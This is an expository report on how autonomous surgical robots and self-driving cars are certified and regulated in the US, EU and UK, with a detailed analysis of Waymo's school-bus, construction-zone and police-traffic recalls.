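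Retraining a surgical policy raises the same difficulty with much less data. Further training on the same demonstrations lowered the score of Bao and colleagues' network on the block task from 86% to 34%. Yee and colleagues' first policy scored 81% in simulation and worked on a rabbit cadaver. For the live rabbits, they kept its design but trained a new network from scratch on the live recordings. The earlier tests therefore support the design, and only three live operations tested the finished network on living tissue.

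## How surgical robots are certified

The evidence a maker needs to sell a surgical robot depends mainly on how much harm the robot could do and whether a similar device is already on the market. In the United States, the FDA reviews the whole machine for a stated use, so it does not certify a learned policy separately.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices only have to follow general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a specific type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk and usually need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer has to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself.

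Most surgical robots reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer compares the robot with a predicate, a device that is already legally on sale. The FDA clears the robot if it has the same intended use, its new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

If a new type of robot has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new category with its own special controls. Later robots can use the first one as their predicate. The examples in the table come from *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025), a draft white paper by surgeons.

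| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device on the market | Maestro, which holds and moves the endoscope |
| De Novo | That general and special controls are enough to manage the risk | Versius and MIRA, which a surgeon operates |
| PMA | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence | An imaging system that checks the edges of a removed breast tumour (under review in 2025) |

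Guzman and colleagues describe PMA as rare for surgical tools that use AI.

A 510(k) clearance may involve no tests on patients. One version of the da Vinci lets the surgeon adjust the depth of the pivot at the incision. According to Innolitics (2023), which summarises FDA clearances, the evidence for this feature consisted of software tests, a study of how people use it and tests of how long the parts last. According to Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*, the manufacturer supplied only bench tests for an update to those instruments. Relying on such evidence is defensible while a surgeon controls every movement and can compensate for small faults, but it would be much harder to defend for a robot that selects where to pull without the surgeon's input.

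Claims about patients' health need evidence from patients. To remove a warning about prostate cancer surgery from the da Vinci's label, the manufacturer showed from the records of 24,350 patients that survival was no worse than after surgery without the robot (Innolitics, *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)*). For studies of new uses, the FDA expects an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial on patients before the device is cleared for that use. In 2021 it also asked for long-term follow-up of cancer patients and for rules on when to stop a trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021) objected that manufacturers were offering a better surgical tool, not a cancer treatment. That objection would be weaker for an autonomous robot, because the robot would choose where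 to cut, which determines how much of the tumour is left behind.

### Why autonomy can change the route

In August 2026, Agler told developers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, and that "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (premarket approval). This is because Class II devices are usually cleared by comparison with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA (2015) described robotic surgical devices as technology that enables the surgeon to control and move instruments. Tests against such a device can show that a new robot follows the surgeon's hand equally well, but not that it would choose the right duct to clip.

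If the FDA decides that autonomy raises different questions of safety, the robot is not equivalent to its predicate and falls into Class III by default. The manufacturer can then apply for PMA, or request De Novo classification if it can show that special controls would manage the risk.

Maestro has some autonomy and still received 510(k) clearance. Its software recognises instruments in the endoscope's image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. If the camera moves wrongly, the surgeon briefly loses the view and can stop working until it returns. Pausing would not undo the damage if a robot cut the wrong duct. How autonomous a robot is therefore seems to matter less for classification than the harm it can do before somebody stops it.

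Guzman and colleagues would write a similar principle into the rules. Their highest risk tier includes any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself, and they want randomised trials for it. However, they also put Versius and MIRA in this tier, although a surgeon starts every action those robots take. The tier therefore mixes novelty and autonomy as reasons for caution, even though a new arm needs tests of its mechanics and a new policy needs tests of its decisions.

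### What the FDA had cleared by 2023

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases in December 2023, screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots cleared since 2015. On their scale of autonomy, described in the first section, 86% of the robots were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls the movements, and 6%, or three robots, were at Level 3. The FDA had recognised machine learning in only two of the 49, although more manufacturers advertised it.

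Level 3 includes robots that mill bone to a plan. The surgeon plans the cut on a CT scan. Staff then fix the bone in place and touch it with a probe at several points so the software can match the bone to the scan. The robot mills the planned shape while the surgeon watches.

Cutting bone is easier to bound than removing a gallbladder. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so the software has a complete map of the region it may cut before it starts. If the bone shifts, a sensor can detect the movement directly. The robot can also stop at almost any moment, because a stationary tool in a fixed bone does little harm.

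Other robots on the American market limit their tasks in different ways. ARTAS removes hair follicles from the scalp one at a time, so a single mistake affects a tiny piece of skin. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet, within limits the surgeon first marks on an ultrasound image. Soft tissue can therefore be a suitable target if a person draws the boundary and the tool's reach is short. None of these robots has to tell anatomical structures apart during the operation.

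### The draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), it appears to be the first formal guidance on these devices from the FDA's device centre. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists the topics covered by the 50-page draft. The table pairs some of these topics with a measurement that could serve as evidence.

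| Subject of the draft | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| System stability | Whether the instrument shakes or drifts while the surgeon's hand is still |
| Latency | The longest delay between a hand movement and the instrument's response |
| Motion and position control | The distance between the commanded and actual position of the tip |
| Software | Whether every safety requirement has a test that the software passes |
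| Clinical data | Injuries, and operations that surgeons had to finish without the robot |

The draft also covers visualisation, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, labelling and training. These matter for an autonomous robot too, but none of them tests the robot's decisions.

According to Medmarc's summary, the draft covers robots under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them. A robot that stitches by itself while a surgeon watches could arguably fit both categories. Manufacturers need to know which category such a robot belongs to, because that determines whether the recommended tests apply to it.

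According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, called for a more risk-based and less prescriptive text in a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service.

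AdvaMed's request has some merit, because a fixed list of tests can require unnecessary tests of a simple robot and miss the main hazard of an unusual one. But if every manufacturer designs its own tests, hospitals and regulators cannot easily compare the results. The FDA could sensibly prescribe tests for quantities that all robots share, such as latency, and let the risk of the task determine the rest. It plans to finalise the guidance in its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

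### The workshop on autonomous and remote robots

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience and help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical questions and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

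With both remote and autonomous robots, a person may be unable to intervene in time. A remote robot's connection adds delay and may fail. One solution is to give the robot enough autonomy to hold still or withdraw safely when it loses contact, so a remote robot may need an autonomous fallback even if the surgeon performs the whole operation.

A workshop does not set requirements, and the FDA still has no dedicated guidance for manufacturers of autonomous surgical robots. But according to Medmarc, the federal health research agency ARPA-H has already announced up to $175.3 million over five years for these robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

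### Standards for risk, software and robotic surgery

Manufacturers organise much of their evidence around international standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm, reduces the risks and checks the risk that remains. It should try to remove a hazard by design before adding a protective device, and should rely on warnings and training only for risks that neither can remove.

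Suppose a network misjudges the position of a vessel in 1 of 200 operations, and the instrument injures the vessel in 1 of 20 such cases. The probability of injury is

1/200 × 1/20 = 1/4,000

A protective stop that prevents 90% of these injuries would reduce their rate from 1 in 4,000 procedures to 1 in 40,000. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. At that volume, the stop would reduce these injuries from 775 a year to about 78.

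The manufacturer has to set and justify its own criteria for how many injuries are acceptable, because ISO 14971 does not specify a number. It also needs data to support its estimates. By the rule of three, the company would need about 600 operations without a misjudged vessel to support the figure of 1 in 200 with 95% confidence.

IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain software. Manufacturers assign software to class A if it cannot cause an unacceptable risk, class B if it could contribute to a minor injury, and class C if it could contribute to serious injury or death. Class C requires the most detailed design documents and tests. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, so a low estimated failure rate does not lower the class, but protection outside the software can. An independent safety filter with its own processor and sensors might count as such protection.

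IEC 62304 is poorly suited to learned policies. Engineers can document and test the short program that runs a network, but the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no design document explains what each one does. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the standard with a policy that fails on scarred tissue. Finding such failures requires tests on representative patients.

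IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotic surgical equipment to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. Much of it concerns basic safety, such as protection from moving parts, and essential performance. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, such as holding an instrument still. If a robot's pivot can drift up to 5 mm before tissue is at risk, the manufacturer can make that limit part of the essential performance and test that the robot stays within it during faults such as a power loss.

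These standards describe how a manufacturer should find hazards and organise tests, but none specifies how often a learned policy may choose the wrong action.

### Updating a model after clearance

A change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety normally needs a new submission to the FDA. For a network that its manufacturer retrains every few months, this would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer may then make them without a further submission. Guzman and colleagues describe its three parts:

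- The description of modifications states what may change, for example retraining a camera-control network on images of new instruments.
- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will test the new version and what result it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

Repeated attempts can undermine such a protocol. Suppose a retrained network passes only if it makes no serious error in 3,000 test cases, which limits its error rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence. A version with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains 20 such versions and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is

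1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure. Reusing the same cases would also be a problem because the developers could gradually adapt the network to them.

A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. It may cover retraining a network that tracks instruments, but letting the same robot start to cut would effectively make it a different device, and the manufacturer should expect to file a new submission.

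A plan also helps little if the hospital changes instead of the software. Guzman and colleagues warn of performance drift, in which a network becomes less accurate because patients or ways of working no longer resemble its training data. They argue that current rules give too little direction on how to detect and respond to drift. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, and intends to finalise it in the same fiscal year as the guidance on surgical robots.

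Building a policy on another company's general model further complicates certification, because that company may change the model. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA asked how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One idea is that model developers could give the FDA confidential files about their models, which it could consult when reviewing a device. The device's manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Keeping a fixed copy of the model on a surgical robot would at least prevent changes between operations.

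### The European Union

In the EU, surgical robots come under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it throughout the EU. The regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, although for familiar technology the evaluation can use existing data.

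The EU classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. Surgeon-controlled robots such as the da Vinci are typically in Class IIb. A separate rule puts treatment devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identifies the bile duct in its camera images and decides where to clip could well meet this definition. The case for a lower class is stronger for a robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan. Autonomy can therefore lead to a stricter review, as in the United States, but in the EU the classification rule itself refers to the machine's role in deciding on treatment.

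The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. The Act adds requirements for suitable training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which the notified body can check together with the medical requirements. A later change does not require a new assessment if the manufacturer described it in advance and the original assessment covered it. This resembles the American change control plan.

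As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed reforming the medical device rules, which would also remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices and let the Commission add AI requirements through the device rules instead. A robot with a learned policy already needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation.

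### From tissue outside the body to a patient

A robot like SRT-H, which has operated only on organs outside the body, would first have to work on living tissue that bleeds and moves with each breath. Animal studies can test this as well as the robot's fallbacks. Researchers could cause a small bleed, cover the camera lens or pause the robot halfway through placing a clip, then check whether it reaches a state from which a surgeon can continue.

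The manufacturer would also have to define the product, including who loads the clips and changes the instruments, what the surgeon must watch, and when the surgeon should take over. It would then have to test whether surgeons take over in time. The FDA's final guidance on human factors information covers what to include in a submission about such tests. The guidance was the subject of a town hall in July 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026).

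A first trial in patients would need a surgeon ready to take over, a fixed version of the software and a stopping rule. Suppose the rule ends the trial after two serious injuries among the first 20 patients. If the robot injures 0.3% of patients, the chance of stopping early is about 0.2%. The chance rises to 61% if it injures 10% of patients and 93% if it injures 20%. Such a rule would usually stop the trial of a very dangerous robot, but it would often miss one that injures one patient in ten.

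Showing that the robot is about as safe as surgeons takes far more patients. Suppose both injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, and the company wants an 80% chance of showing that the robot's rate is less than 0.3 percentage points higher. With the usual statistical threshold, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.003² ≈ 5,200 patients

A trial of more than 10,000 patients before sale is unlikely. The company would probably have to measure warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as misplaced clips and takeovers by the surgeon, and show that they predict injuries. It would then have to keep counting injuries once hospitals start using the robot.

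## How automated cars are approved, and what operation has revealed

In the United States, a surgical robot needs the FDA's permission before sale, but a new car doesn't need anyone's approval. Manufacturers themselves certify that it meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard covers how well automated driving software drives. NHTSA can intervene once the car is in use, and states can decide which driverless cars may operate on their roads.

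### Recalls and state permits

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and fix it, which counts as a recall even if no car goes back to a workshop. For robotaxis the fix is usually a software update, which the company may have installed long before the recall. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars for software that predated a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The fault had led to 16 reported collisions with objects such as gates and chains, according to the CBS News report *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles*.

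If no fix is ready, the company can restrict the cars' operation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. If the agency doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

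California also requires permits, and *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) describes the stages under the state's April 2026 rules. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy. Each test phase for light vehicles takes at least 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only show a rate below 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 78 times the human rate of 77. The requirement can screen out a very poor system, but meeting it provides almost no evidence about whether a car is as safe as a human driver.

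The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues these permits and can restrict or withdraw them. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service, and in August 2026 it approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The state can act faster through permits than through a recall, because it can take cars off the road before anyone has found the cause of a problem.

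### Type approval in Europe and the new UN rules

In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Engineers examine the documents and test sample cars, and the manufacturer must build later cars to match the approved type. Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in countries that adopt them.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. Its original text contains a limit on motion much like those of RSS. If a slower car cuts in visibly enough, the automated car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

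v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the difference in speed in m/s. This is the time needed by a car that responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². With a difference of 10 m/s, it comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

A driverless taxi needs more than one formula per manoeuvre, so the UN has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It would require the manufacturer to provide a safety management system, a safety case, tests and reports from operation. The UN's working party on automated vehicles backed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June. If adopted then, it would normally take effect the following January. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States and China, which do not use UN type approvals.

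The EU already has its own rules for vehicles without a driver. Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, covers vehicles in a predefined area, trips between fixed hubs, and automated parking. It limits approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of a type per year. The European Commission announced in March 2025 that it would loosen this limit, starting with automated parking.

The regulation also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is stricter than matching human drivers in the United States, where the death rate corresponds to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph. Showing that cars meet the target only by driving them would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars that never stop. An approval authority therefore has to rely mostly on the manufacturer's argument and on tests of chosen situations.

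Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act requires automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to drive legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. An authorised company, not the person in the car, is responsible for how the car drives.

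American federal proposals are more limited. The three rule changes that NHTSA announced in September 2025 only adapt equipment standards to cars without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require safety cases and raise the annual limit on exemptions from the equipment standards from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles per manufacturer.

### Four standards for four kinds of evidence

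Much of the evidence behind an approval or a safety case follows industry standards. The table applies four of them to a car that has to stop for a school bus.

| Standard | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electronics and software | The brake computer fails as the car approaches the bus |
| ISO 21448 | A search for situations in which a system without faults causes harm | Low sun hides the flashing lights |
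| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, suitable data and monitoring for AI components | The training images include buses at night and from the side |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers the whole system and its operation | Evidence that the car stays stopped until the children have crossed |

ISO 26262 assigns each hazardous fault an integrity level from A to D, based on the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily people can control the outcome. For the most severe harm in a common situation, a fault that most drivers could control gets level C, and one that few could control gets level D. Removing the driver can therefore raise the level, even if the electronics stay the same. For level D, the standard suggests a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour.

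Of the four, ISO 21448 most directly addresses the problem of incomplete models. It covers systems that work as designed and still cause harm because the specification left something out or the sensors and algorithms perform too poorly. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a reflection that resembles a lane marking. They classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can test known hazards directly, but they have to search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions or running simulations, and they can never be sure they have found them all.

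ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to machine learning. Engineers have to state what a network must achieve, show that the data represent the operational design domain and analyse the remaining errors. It does not set an acceptable error rate, and UL 4600 does not set one for the whole car. UL 4600 lists many topics for the developer to address, including maintenance and remote staff, and requires an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation that would show if a claim in the safety case were false.

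### A published safety case, taken apart

Waymo published the structure of its safety case in 2023. The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument divides hazards into three groups: vehicle design, driving behaviour and daily operation. Waymo keeps most of the evidence private, but it has published one part of the argument about driving behaviour in enough detail to examine.

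| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When somebody else creates a danger, the car avoids harm at least as well as an unimpaired driver who is always watching |
| Argument | The software should do at least as well as a computer model of such a driver in reconstructed fatal crashes |
| Evidence | In 16 reconstructions from Arizona, the software avoided 12 crashes and the model driver 10; the risk of serious injury fell by 93% and 84% |

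The comparison is demanding because no real driver is always watching. But the software's lead is two crashes, which another 16 reconstructions could easily reverse. The argument also depends on human crashes being a good sample of what an automated car will meet, and they include none of the mistakes that only software makes.

Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not contradict this claim. The safety case needs a separate claim about obeying the law around school buses, with its own indicator, such as the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters. Waymo may well have an unpublished claim of this kind. The British requirement to drive legally would make such a claim hard to omit.

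### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo gave its explanation in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off.

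Waymo knows of 12 citations linked to its cars illegally passing school buses, and of no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, and a software update reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall in December. It considered the update sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

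The software had a constraint to wait for the bus, but it gave higher priority to getting out of the way. The error was in its prediction of what the bus would do. Testing could probably have revealed this, because a simulated bus can stand still with its stop arm out for as long as needed. But the test would have had to continue until the bus left, because the software would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped.

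The update did not end the problem. The Robot Report writes that Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes by the time of the recall, five of them after Waymo told the district about software updates. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was loading children, for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

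An automated car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are a poor standard for this situation.

In this case, the system lacked a constraint on the remote assistant's answer. For example, a car whose cameras detect an extended stop arm could stay stopped until a second assistant agrees that it can move. The wrong model here was the assistant's understanding of the scene, and the NTSB has not yet explained that error. The company could measure how often such errors occur by testing its assistants on recorded scenes with known answers. If assistants were wrong 1% of the time and the fleet requested help with 1,000 school buses a week, they would give about ten cars a week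 permission to pass a bus illegally.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

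This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the fix, then 4 a month for six months after it. Most incidents (24 of 44) would have come after the fix, although the rate had fallen by 60%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

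Waymo told reporters that it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record and report the car, and schools close for much of the summer. Koopman had already written in early 2026, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall did not fully address the problem. The January incident supports Koopman because reordering the software's priorities could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

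In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a pupil who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB, and the child reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision, including whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

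With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 17 mph needs 11 metres to stop. At 10 mph it needs less than 5. The question is whether Waymo set a low enough speed limit for its cars near places where children may be hidden. Simulation can show which collisions each limit would prevent, but people still have to choose the limit.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones months before California acted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began resuming the trips on 25 June.

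The filing gives two causes. In some cases, the software did not recognise the construction zone, so its model of the road was wrong. In others, it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In these cases, as with the school buses, the software had the constraint but ranked it too low. A controller that ranks its constraints needs tests in which two of them conflict, such as a line of cones on one side and a fast-approaching truck on the other.

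Seven entries in one day also show why fleet miles are not independent trials. All the cars run the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one will probably mislead the next. The operator could limit the damage by closing a stretch of road to all its cars after the first one goes wrong. Waymo's June remedy included similar operational changes, to better identify planned construction zones and let remote staff help more.

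The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November.

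Eight incidents in 37 days is an average of one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent, the fleet would have to drive for about two weeks without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all, but they come in clusters, so it would take longer. Waymo could test faster by setting up many arrangements of cones on a closed track, including the ones that had misled its cars. Such tests could well have caught the May failure, but they could not cover every arrangement that a road crew might use.

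### The California freeway bar

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV cited two incidents, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

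Another possible cause of passing the police is that software can mistake a police car weaving slowly across the lanes for an obstacle to overtake. The constraint would be never to pass a police car that is holding back traffic, and the hard part is recognising when one is doing so. Such operations are rare on any given road, but the police know them well and could help Waymo stage them.

Waymo responded that the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and described the episodes as largely isolated. It still paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, but continued surface-street service and freeway tests with trained staff. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered driverless freeway trips.

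Nobody outside Waymo can tell how isolated the incidents were without knowing how many freeway miles its cars have driven. The absence of collisions is weak reassurance, since construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't establish that its cars are safe in construction zones, because few of its miles pass through them. To return, the company has to show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

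### The two recalls of 19 November

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still developing a remedy. The second covers intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November. A company spokesperson described both recalls as standard steps in its safety process.

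The missing constraint seems to have been that an instruction to stop remains valid until someone cancels it. The software apparently did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of view, so its estimated state was wrong. Storing a hand signal for a few seconds is much easier than recognising it, which is a difficult perception problem. The error would have been easy to test for by having a van drive between an officer and a waiting car.

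Press reports give very different numbers of vehicles for these events, mostly because each describes a different filing.

| Filing | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Freeway construction recall, June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 |
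| Closed-lane and manual traffic control recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each |

The first figure is an estimate from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the later recall numbers rose as the fleet grew. The 4,488 vehicles include some with the fifth generation of Waymo's system and some with the sixth. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 for the November recalls, but that number is from June.

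The 2,895 vehicles in the query are probably those from the December recall that are still in service. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, calls them nearly three quarters of the company's vehicles, which fits a fleet of 3,871 (75%) but not one of 4,488 (65%).

### Whether prior approval would have helped

Under type approval, a manufacturer has to check whether a software update affects what the authority approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the manufacturer releases the update. The August 2025 release might have needed an extension, but the authority would have caught the defect only if its tests included a long wait beside a school bus.

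Prior approval would also delay repairs. Waymo began to install its school-bus fix six days after deciding on it, and a formal review could easily have taken longer. As a compromise modeled on the FDA's change control plans, a regulator could agree in advance on a set of test situations that every release has to pass, and add a new one after each incident. The company could then install a fix as soon as it passed, and later releases would be less likely to repeat the old failure.

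### Another operator

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had similar problems with a much smaller fleet. In May 2025 it recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. A car had slowly approached the road from the side and stopped. The Zoox software had predicted that the car would keep moving, so the robotaxi braked too late. It violated the ordinary safety constraint of not hitting another car because its model again mispredicted what another driver would do. A simulation in which the other car sometimes stops and sometimes continues could have revealed this weakness.

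In December 2025 Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near junctions. Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. The fleets differ too much in size and routes to compare the companies' safety by number of recalls. But Zoox's crash makes it unlikely that only Waymo's software wrongly predicts what other drivers will do.
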